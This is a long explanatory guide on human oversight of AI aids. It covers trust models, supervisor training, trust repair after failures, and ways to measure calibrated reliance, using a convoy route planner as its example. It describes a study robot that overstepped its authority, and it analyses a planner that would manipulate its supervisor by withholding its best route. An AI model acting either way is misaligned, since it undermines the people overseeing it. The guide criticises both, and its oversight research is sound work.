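Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely.

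The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a purely military convoy planner. It would apply to a civilian route planner only if the planner fell into one of the Act's high-risk categories. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

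Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. All the pilots in the flight-planning experiment could reject the computer's route, but four of the ten who received it automatically chose the dangerous one. A developer could therefore provide all the controls the article lists and still need to test whether supervisors use them.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft systems, which come under separate EU aviation rules. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, separates AI that assists a person (level 1) from human-AI teaming (level 2), and divides teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system does its share of the tasks under a division agreed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system work on a problem together and need a shared understanding of the situation.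 A planner that only suggests routes for a pilot to choose from belongs at level 1. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

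## Training supervisors and managing trust after errors and updates

A supervisor's trust in the planner rises and falls as its suggestions turn out right or wrong. Trainers can use this by showing supervisors some of the planner's failures, because people who have seen an automated aid fail are better at catching its later mistakes of the same kind.

### A model of trust over many suggestions

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predict a person's trust from a machine's record of successes and failures. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and the predicted trust is its mean:

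trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight s to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight f to β. For most people f is larger than s, so a failure usually moves trust further than a success does.

The table shows a hypothetical supervisor's trust over ten suggestions, the sixth of which is wrong. Her trust starts at 60%. The weights, s = 20 and f = 50, come from an illustration by Guo and Yang.

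| Suggestion | Outcome | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | Right | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | Right | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 3 | Right | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 4 | Right | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| 5 | Right | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 6 | Wrong | 160 | 90 | 64% |
| 7 | Right | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| 8 | Right | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| 9 | Right | 220 | 90 | 71% |
| 10 | Right | 240 | 90 | 73% |

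The failure lowers her trust by 16 points, and the planner would need ten right suggestions in a row to bring it back to 80%. The drop is larger when the failure comes earlier. It would have been 20 points if the first suggestion had been wrong, and 13 if the tenth had been. Her trust would end at 73% whenever the failure came, because the model counts successes and failures without regard to their order.

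Over a long period, trust settles at a level that depends on the planner's reliability r:

settled trust = r × s / [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

For a planner that is right 90% of the time, this gives 78%. If we read trust as the share of suggestions she expects to be right, this supervisor will always underestimate the planner, however much experience she gains. Only someone who weighs successes and failures equally would settle at 90%.

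Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. They rated their trust after every trial. The model used their first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, although the researchers had simplified both to use only the drones' record. The new model's error rose to 0.085 when it used a rating only every 25 trials.

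The model assumes that the person learns at once whether the machine was right, but a convoy supervisor who accepts a detour may never find out. The model also predicts the trust people report, which may not match whether they accept the next suggestion.

### Why an average curve misleads

Some of the 39 participants didn't fit the model. Guo and Yang call those whose trust swung widely "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did "disbelievers".

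*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) examined such differences among 51 people supervising a simulated team of search robots. The participants chose how far apart the robots spread out, did subtractions as a second task, and reported each rise or fall in their trust. The researchers fitted a model to each person, with separate settings for when the robots were finding survivors faster than before and when they were finding them more slowly.

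The fitted models fell into three clusters. The researchers labelled 59.2% of participants "ambivalent", meaning their trust rose and fell at about the same rate. Another 32.6% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8.2% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. The labels describe how trust changes and don't indicate a participant's level of trust. The percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51, and four people are a weak basis for describing optimists in general.

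Suppose a planner's mistake lowers a pessimistic supervisor's trust by 30 points and an optimistic supervisor's by 5. An average curve predicts a loss of about 18 points for both. A trainer who relied on that curve might give them the same refresher course, but the pessimist may need practice in accepting good suggestions and the optimist in spotting bad ones.

In the search-robot data, the single average model had a larger maximum error than any of the three cluster models. This comparison favours small clusters, because the largest error among four people will tend to be smaller than the largest among 49. The cluster models for pessimists and optimists also had a smaller maximum error than the individual models. Williams and colleagues explain that some people responded differently in their second session, so a model fitted closely to the first predicted the second poorly. Trainers should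 therefore not treat a label from one session as a fixed trait.

### Approval habits in the field

Experiments lasting an hour or two can't show how people supervise a machine after hundreds of sessions. Anthropic has published data on users of Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. In an early study, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%, according to the online summary jc-aiwiki, which also reports that the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

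Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks unusual. That could be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

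More recent data suggest that step-by-step approval becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

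Anthropic used these results to defend its decision to replace most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Even so, the decline within a session is a warning for anyone who plans to send a convoy supervisor dozens of routine requests. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine a whole plan more closely than a single step, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

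### Practising with an aid that makes mistakes

Experiencing a machine's failure prepares people better than being warned that it can fail. Researchers in Berlin have shown this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and proposes a diagnosis, which participants can check by opening the relevant gauges.

In an experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some participants received wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid might fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that these participants paid no more attention to the gauges when the aid gave no diagnosis.

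Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse case with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned everyone about failures, and for half the students the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Students who made the error | Warned only | Warned and trained with misses |
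|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Practice with missed faults did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. A supervisor who has practised only with false alarms may likewise be unprepared when the planner misses an ambush or suggests a detour over a weak bridge.

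*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then either 5 or 20 correct ones, then another wrong one. The other half had the same sequence without the early error. Of the students who had seen no earlier error, 20.4% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

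Students who saw an early error still trusted the aid less than the other group did after 15 correct diagnoses. They also made better decisions, so a trainer who tried to restore their trust could have made them worse at catching errors. However, the experiment didn't measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, and wrongly rejecting a suggestion is the more serious mistake for the convoy in the worked example.

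The results also show a weakness in the Beta model. When the aid failed for the first time after 20 correct diagnoses, average trust fell slightly below its starting level. With the weights in the earlier table, the model predicts a rise from 60% to 84% over the same sequence. A long good record may protect trust less than the model implies.

People who see automation make errors in training can still accept its wrong advice later. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed to check it, and four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. The Berlin experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". They tested people within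 hours of the training, so they can't show how soon supervisors need a refresher.

### A training sequence

Supervisors should first learn to judge routes without the planner. Reichenbach and colleagues had their students spend about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand, then pass a 45-minute test, before introducing the aid. A convoy supervisor trained this way knows how to check a detour. The trainer can also record how often the supervisor is right in each kind of terrain, which shows both where the planner is more often right.

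The trainer then introduces the planner's known errors, using its measured reliability in each condition and an example of each failure. For suggestions that rely on old reports in towns, the example might be a detour around a roadblock that is no longer there. Supervisors should learn how to respond to such suggestions as well as how often the planner fails, because even these detours can be worth taking.

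Supervisors then do exercises in which some suggestions are wrong, without knowing which. The exercises should cover every kind of error that testers look for, from false alarms to routes planned for the wrong goal.

Trainers have to make errors more common than they are in real use to give supervisors enough practice, but this can teach supervisors to distrust a good planner. In the Beta model, the supervisor who started at 60% would have 50% trust after an exercise with 14 right and 6 wrong suggestions, even if the planner is right 95% of the time on open roads. The trainer should tell supervisors that the exercise exaggerates the error rate and finish with a longer run at the realistic rate.

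After each decision, the simulator can show what was on both roads. The feedback should score the decision separately from the result. If a supervisor with no other information follows an alert under setting A and the avoided road turns out to have been clear, the detour lost 20 minutes but the decision was correct. If the trainer marks that decision as a mistake, the supervisor will learn to reject detours that the convoy needs.

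### After the planner fails

Suppose the planner sends a convoy towards a bridge that can't carry its heaviest vehicle, and engineers find that its town maps lack weight limits. Staff should tell supervisors the cause and where it applies: "The planner has no weight limits for bridges in towns. Its limits for main roads are correct." A general apology would leave supervisors guessing which other routes are affected.

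A specific statement about what failed may keep distrust from spreading to other functions. Bahner and colleagues note that distrust of one function spread to others in an earlier study by Muir and Moray, whereas the students in their own study distinguished between the aid's alarms and its diagnoses. If nobody knows the cause yet, staff have to assume that the error affects a wider range of suggestions.

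They can then restrict the planner only where the fault affects it. In towns, it could keep raising alerts while the supervisor chooses the detour by hand. Switching it off everywhere would be much worse, because the convoy would also lose the planner's sound suggestions.

After the repair, staff should lift the restriction when tests in the affected condition support it. The 3/n rule gives the number of error-free town routes needed to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to an acceptable level. The commander should choose the number beforehand, so that nobody can stop testing after the first good run.

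### Apologies, promises and reduced autonomy

Esterwood and Robert tested whether a robot can repair trust through apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to Kalluri's summary in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), none of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after three violations. Apologies worked better when people thought the robot could feel emotion. The summary needs some caution, because Kalluri describes another piece of research as covering 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

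A promise may be more convincing if the machine also gives up some authority. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission where 30 participants each led two robots. After about four minutes, one robot enlisted the other's help without asking the participant, who was supposed to decide. It then promised to do better. For half the participants, the robot also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and these participants could press a button to stop it from working with the other robot.

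| Average trust rating | Promise only | Promise and less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| After the violation | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| End of the mission | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Trust continued to fall in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The simulation also became very slow towards the end, and several participants complained about slow robots, which may have lowered the final ratings. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it, so most wanted the extra control even though it didn't raise their trust.

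The robot had overstepped its authority but had not made a poor rescue decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people recover from bad advice. Kroon recorded how willing participants were to send the second robot when asked, but not whether sending it was the right choice. Neither the ratings nor this measure can show whether a repair restored accurate reliance.

Unlike an apology, the message about bridge limits helps the supervisor identify which suggestions to check. To find out whether a trust repair works, testers would have to count how many right suggestions supervisors accept and how many wrong ones they reject, both inside and outside the affected condition. Kalluri's own computer simulation illustrates the danger of measuring trust instead. The scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust score (73.2) and the lowest task success (33.4%). These results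 come from programmed rules rather than people, but they show that a team can score high on trust while failing at its work.

### Retraining after an update

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's ability never changes, and a software update breaks that assumption. Suppose the supervisor from the table, starting again at 60%, sees 100 suggestions in towns, 90 of them right. Her trust reaches 78%. An update then lowers the planner's reliability in towns to 60%. After 20 more suggestions, 12 of them right, her trust is still 69%. It would fall to 50% about 165 suggestions after the update and eventually settle at 38%.

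Real supervisors may forget old experience faster than in the model, but staff shouldn't leave them to discover a change through accidents. Distrust can also outlast its cause, so a supervisor may keep rejecting town detours long after developers have added the bridge limits.

Before using a new version, supervisors should see its test results for each condition next to the old version's. They can then practise on scenarios where the two versions give different suggestions. If the versions differ on 24 of 200 test scenarios, an experienced supervisor will learn more from those 24 than from repeating the whole course. The exercise should include any new kind of error, since practice with the old kinds may not carry over. If a change affects only towns, and tests confirm that the planner behaves as before elsewhere, supervisors need retraining only for towns.

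Colleagues' opinions need updating too. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta approach to teams in which people tell each other how much they trust a robot. In its model, someone who hears a figure different from their own shifts their trust towards it, and shifts it further if they trust the person reporting it. A supervisor coming on shift can therefore pick up a colleague's distrust of the planner over a fault that developers have already fixed. People in the model report their trust as a single number, but a useful handover would state the planner's version, what went wrong and under what condition.

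### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

Between training sessions, the display can respond to a supervisor's behaviour. Okamura and Yamada proposed prompts that appear only when a system detects over-trust or under-trust, so they do not interrupt people who rely on it appropriately.

A route planner would need a separate trigger for each condition. Accepting ten detours in a row is reasonable on open roads with fresh reports, where the planner is nearly always right. Accepting ten in towns with old reports, without opening any of the reports, suggests over-trust. The prompt should request only a check, not a rejection, and might read: "You accepted the last five town detours without checking the report. Suggestions like these were right 40% of the time in testing. Check this one if the convoy can keep moving."

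A trigger that reacts too soon will prompt careful supervisors unnecessarily. Someone who checks 60% of such suggestions, independently of one another, has a 6% chance of leaving any given three in a row unchecked and a 1% chance of leaving any given five unchecked. Waiting for more evidence reduces unnecessary prompts but lets a careless supervisor accept more bad suggestions before the prompt appears.

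### Planners that adapt to the supervisor's trust

Some researchers would go further and let the machine adjust its actions to its estimate of how much a person trusts it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models a person's trust in a robot that clears a table. The person can step in, for example to protect a wine glass, or let the robot pick up the object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and people with high trust appeared to lose more after a failure. Using this model, a robot could move the plastic bottles first and attempt the glass once the person trusted it enough to allow this. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) similarly proposes that a robot take its teammate's estimated trust into account when choosing its actions.

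For a route planner, this can mean withholding its best suggestion. Suppose the supervisor has a 50% chance of accepting the best detour, which would save 180 minutes, and a 90% chance of accepting a more familiar one, which would save 120 minutes. Offering the familiar detour saves 108 minutes on average, compared with 90 for the best one. A planner that maximises expected time saved would offer the familiar detour, and the supervisor would not learn that a better one existed.

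This is manipulation if the planner hides the choice, even when every statement on the display is true. It also weakens the supervisor as a safeguard, because a planner that has learned to manage the supervisor's doubts can get its mistakes accepted as easily as its good suggestions.

A defender of a planner that adapts to its supervisor can reply that human advisers do the same. A good staff officer explains more to a sceptical commander, and this is not usually considered manipulation. The comparison supports changing how much the planner explains, but it does not support concealing the best route because the supervisor might refuse it. An officer who did that to a commander would face serious discipline.

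Another defence is to aim for accurate trust instead of high trust. Williams and colleagues hope that a future system will guide supervisors towards "an appropriate equilibrium". A planner with that goal would sometimes have to lower the supervisor's trust in it, which guards against it simply promoting itself. But it can do this reliably only if its estimate of its own reliability is accurate. An overconfident planner would encourage too much trust, so the target level should come from independent tests.

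Designers can keep most of the benefit by letting the planner adapt its explanations and prompts but not its choice of routes. In the example, it would show both detours, its estimate that the less familiar one saves an extra hour, and the evidence for that estimate. The supervisor should also be able to see the planner's estimate of their trust, correct it, and switch the adaptation off.

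## Calculating whether trust is calibrated

Trainers can correct a supervisor's trust only if they know whether it is too high or too low. The simplest method is to ask the supervisor, but people's ratings of a planner often don't match how they use it. Testers can instead calculate calibration from a record of the supervisor's decisions, but the result depends on which decisions they count and what they compare them with.

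### Trust questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire about trust in automation. Respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for example that it is reliable. Researchers subtract each distrust answer from 8, so that a high number always means more trust, and then add up all twelve numbers. The total runs from 12 to 84, the same range as the RoboLeader ratings.

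The total can hide careless answers. Someone who marks 7 for every statement, including the ones about deception and harm, scores 54, which is above the midpoint of 48. Testers should also look at the trust and distrust answers separately.

Later questionnaires divide trust into parts. Körber's 2018 questionnaire has 19 statements in six groups, which cover topics including the system's reliability, its predictability and its developers' intentions. A supervisor who rates the planner as reliable but unpredictable may need to learn how it chooses routes more than how often it is right. Schaefer's 2016 scale for robots has 40 items, and respondents state what percentage of the time each one applies.

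None of these scores corresponds to a share of right suggestions, even when expressed as a percentage. For example, a supervisor who scores 63 on the twelve statements has 75% of the maximum, but this can't be compared with how often the planner is right. The lowest possible total is 12, so 63 is also 71% of the way up the scale, and neither percentage refers to suggestions. Schaefer's percentages don't solve the problem, because the average includes items such as how often the robot is friendly.

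Testers can ask the supervisor for a forecast that is directly comparable with the planner's record: "Of the next 100 suggestions in towns with old threat reports, how many will be right?" A supervisor who answers 70, when the planner was right 40% of the time in tests, greatly overestimates its accuracy in that condition. The forecast doesn't show what the supervisor will do with a particular suggestion.

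People's ratings of how much they rely on an AI system only moderately predict how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two were positively correlated (r = 0.425), but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

### One log of 200 suggestions

A log of decisions gives more direct evidence. In this invented example, a planner made 200 suggestions, and testers later found that 150 were right and 50 were wrong. Supervisor 1 decided as follows.

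| | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 138 | 20 |
| Rejected | 12 | 30 |
| **Total** | **150** | **50** |

She accepted 138 of the 150 correct suggestions, or 92%. She rejected 30 of the 50 wrong ones, a correct-rejection rate of 60%. Together, she and the planner made 168 correct decisions out of 200, a joint accuracy of 84%. The planner alone would have been right 75% of the time.

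You can calculate sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) from only two of these figures: H, the share of right suggestions she accepted (0.92), and F, the share of wrong suggestions she accepted (0.40). The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a share of 0.50, a positive number for a larger share and a negative number for a smaller one. In a spreadsheet, this function is NORM.S.INV.

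d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.41 − (−0.25) = 1.66

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × [1.41 + (−0.25)] = −0.58

A d′ of 0 would mean she accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rate. Her 1.66 is slightly below the 1.8 to 1.9 that students achieved in the vehicle experiment with confidence labels. The negative c means she leans towards accepting.

Both formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong suggestions follows normal curves of equal width. They also fail when a supervisor accepts all or none of the right suggestions, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, but this can mislead when wrong suggestions are much rarer than right ones. Someone who accepted all 200 suggestions would get a corrected d′ of about 0.38, despite not distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones.

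### Why a matching average is not calibration

Supervisor 2 accepts 75% of the suggestions at random, without reading them, so on average he accepts 75% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. The table compares him with supervisor 1 and with someone who accepts everything. The last row uses the losses from the worked convoy example, which are 180 minutes for each wrong rejection and 20 minutes for each wrong acceptance.

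| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suggestions accepted | 79% | 75% | 100% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 92% | 75% | 100% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| d′ | 1.66 | 0 | Undefined |
| c | −0.58 | −0.67 | Undefined |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Minutes lost to errors | 2,560 | 7,500 | 1,000 |

Supervisor 2 cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and he does worse than he would by accepting everything. But his acceptance rate equals the planner's reliability, so a tester who compared only those two averages would call his trust perfectly calibrated and supervisor 1's slightly too high.

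Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn against confusing how often people follow advice with how well they decide. In their example, an AI system makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If those are the seven right ones, every decision is correct. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones, only four of the ten decisions are correct.

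The last row of the table also shows a problem with accuracy. Supervisor 1 makes more correct decisions than someone who accepts everything, but the convoy loses 1,560 more minutes under her supervision. Her 12 wrong rejections account for 2,160 of the 2,560 minutes it loses in total.

Her bias explains why. The earlier formula for the best bias, where p is the planner's reliability, treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Including the loss from a wrong acceptance (L) and the benefit of a correct one (B) changes it to:

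best c = ln[(1 − p) × L / (p × B)] / d′

Her best value under the earlier formula is −0.66, close to her actual −0.58. With the convoy's losses, her best value is about −2.0. At that setting she would accept nearly every right suggestion and about 88% of the wrong ones, and the convoy would lose about 940 minutes, only 60 fewer than if she accepted everything. Her judgement therefore adds little on this route, even when she uses it as well as possible. To add much more, she would need a higher d′, which would take better information or more practice at spotting errors.

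Reporting d′ and c separately also prevents testers from mistaking a change in bias for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. People overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them.

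### Including the supervisor's own first answer

The log doesn't show what supervisor 1 would have done without the planner. When she accepts a correct suggestion, the planner may have changed her mind or confirmed what she already thought.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by having people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Suppose supervisor 1 had to choose between the main road and the detour before each of the 200 suggestions appeared.

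| Her first answer | The suggestion | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | Accepted all 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Accepted 28, rejected 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | Accepted 5, rejected 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Accepted all 15 |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two measures from the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

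Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 28 / 40 = 70%

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 30 / 35 = 86%

These figures lead to a different assessment of her than the original log did. She accepted 92% of right suggestions overall, but only 70% of those that contradicted her own answer. She rejected only 60% of wrong suggestions overall, but when her own answer was right, she kept it 86% of the time. In 15 of the 20 cases where she accepted a wrong suggestion, she had made the same mistake before seeing it. Warning her not to trust the planner too much would do little about those 15 cases, but practice at judging routes might help.

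Both measures leave out the 125 cases where her first answer matched the suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. The omission matters for a convoy because shared mistakes are among the hardest to catch. If the planner and the supervisor both rely on the same out-of-date report, the convoy takes a needless detour and neither measure changes.

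Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. Supervisor 1's first answers were right 72.5% of the time and the planner's were right 75% of the time. Together they were right 84% of the time, which meets this definition. The pair does not meet it if performance is measured in minutes lost, because the planner alone would have lost 1,000 minutes and the pair lost 2,560.

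A two-step test makes people cling to their first guess. Its results also may not apply to a supervisor who sees the threat and the detour together, since Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include an independent judgement before the advice arrives.

### Separating poor judgement from the wrong level of reliance

A supervisor can do badly by following the planner too often or too rarely. She can also follow it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two sources of loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker.

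They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. Supervisor 1 and the planner disagreed 75 times (40 + 35), and she followed it 33 times (28 + 5), so her reliance level is 44%. The ideal decision-maker uses all the available information to choose between the two answers. If that information were always enough to tell which was right, the ideal reliance level would be 40 out of 75, or 53%. Supervisor 1 therefore relies on the planner too little, although her overall acceptance rate of 79% made her trust look slightly too high.

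The framework then compares four results.

| | Correct decisions | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow whichever is better alone, here the planner | 150 | 1,000 |
| Supervisor 1's actual decisions | 168 | 2,560 |
| Best result at her reliance level | 178 | 1,560 |
| Benchmark: best choice between the two answers in every case | 185 | 300 |

The benchmark is 185 instead of 200 because in 15 cases both answers were wrong. To find the best result at her reliance level, testers calculate how many cases she would have got right if she had still followed the planner 33 times, but only when it was right. She would still have rejected seven correct suggestions, so the total falls to 178.

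The gap between 185 and 178 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the planner too rarely. The gap between 178 and her actual 168 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 35 decisions. Her reliance loss is then 20% of what the pair could have gained, and her discrimination loss is 29%.

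The order reverses when losses are counted in minutes, because too little reliance loses 1,260 minutes and poor discrimination loses 1,000. Counting minutes instead of decisions would therefore change a trainer's priority from teaching her to spot errors to teaching her to accept more detours. This is why the framework measures losses in terms of what the decisions are meant to achieve.

Its weak point is the benchmark. The figure of 185 is an upper limit because no supervisor always has enough information to identify the right route. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. For a convoy, the groups could combine terrain with the age of the threat report. The two estimates can be far apart if the groups leave out something supervisors can see, such as the mood in a village.

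Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this caused very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have helped little.

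In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from adding their judgements to the AI's. Testers of a route planner should calculate the baseline and the benchmark before running the test, because it cannot show that good supervision helps if the two are nearly equal.

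### Reward lost through misplaced trust

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a single number, the trust calibration distance:

T = total reward from the best possible decisions − total reward actually obtained

They applied it to existing data, including an experiment in which people used an AI's advice to predict whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each correct prediction earned one point. In one group of 2,400 predictions, people with the AI earned 1,537 points, so the distance was 863. If they had always followed the AI, they would have earned 1,680 points, for a distance of 720.

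The total grows with the number of decisions, so testers should divide by that number before comparing groups. Two other groups in the same experiment had distances of 1,215 and 1,186, which look much worse than 863, but all three groups lost between 0.36 and 0.37 points per prediction.

The distance also depends on how researchers score errors. In another dataset, specialists diagnosed growths in the colon, gaining a point for each correct diagnosis and losing one for each error. With the AI's help, they scored 2,640 points below the maximum of 8,619, a shortfall of 31%. They were wrong in only about 15% of cases, because each error lowered the score by two points compared with a correct diagnosis.

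The distance includes losses that misplaced trust did not cause, so Henrique and Santos are too broad when they interpret it as the reward lost because people trusted the wrong opinion. With one point per correct decision, supervisor 1's distance is 32, her number of errors. In 15 of those cases, both her first answer and the planner's were wrong, so choosing between them could not have produced the right decision. Two supervisors who place their trust equally well can have different distances because one is a worse judge of routes. The distance is still useful as a running total of what the mission loses, measured in minutes if testers can put a value on each outcome.

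The researchers also trained algorithms to estimate the best decision in each case, as an indicator of whose opinion to trust. In the speed-dating group, one algorithm cut the distance from 863 to about 137, but another earned only 960 points, far fewer than the people did. A different algorithm worked best in each of the three datasets. The researchers tested the indicator only on past decisions, so nobody has shown that supervisors would follow it. It also needs prompt and accurate feedback after each decision, which a convoy that takes a detour seldom gets.

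### Decision time, gaze and checks

Testers can also record how long a supervisor takes to decide, where she looks and which reports she opens. These records are useful when nobody knows the right answer, but each can have several explanations. A quick acceptance may be careless, or it may come from an experienced supervisor on an open road with a fresh report. A slow one may mean she was thinking carefully or was on a radio call. The RoboLeader groups in the first experiment took similar time per decision but differed greatly in how many wrong suggestions they rejected.

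An eye tracker shows where someone looked, but not what they understood. In the life-support experiment, some students opened every gauge they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Testers can learn more by asking what a supervisor concluded from a check and whether the check changed their decision.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. The relationships were weak, but a route planner's log should still record opening the planner's explanation separately from opening the patrol report behind it, instead of counting both as "viewed details".

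An average checking rate can mislead, just as an average acceptance rate can. Suppose two supervisors each check half of all suggestions, and half the suggestions concern towns. One checks 80% of the suggestions in towns and 20% of those on open roads, while the other checks 50% in both. If the planner makes most of its errors in towns, the first supervisor is directing her checks much better. Comparing each supervisor's behavior across conditions also reduces the effect of personal habits, since some people are slow or cautious everywhere.

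### How inconsistently researchers use these measures

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten checked whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten others used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also considers the answer people gave before seeing the advice. The other two used a "dominance" approach, which assesses whether the AI's influence on people was good or bad.

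These approaches can give the same behaviour contradictory names. Suppose a supervisor first chooses the wrong road, then sees the planner's correct suggestion and accepts it. This is "appropriate reliance" under the simple approach, "correct AI reliance" under Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance approach.

Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. Supervisor 1's log gives three answers:

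- Wrong suggestions accepted, as a share of all wrong suggestions: 20 / 50 = 40%
- Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice, as a share of all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice: 5 / 35 = 14%
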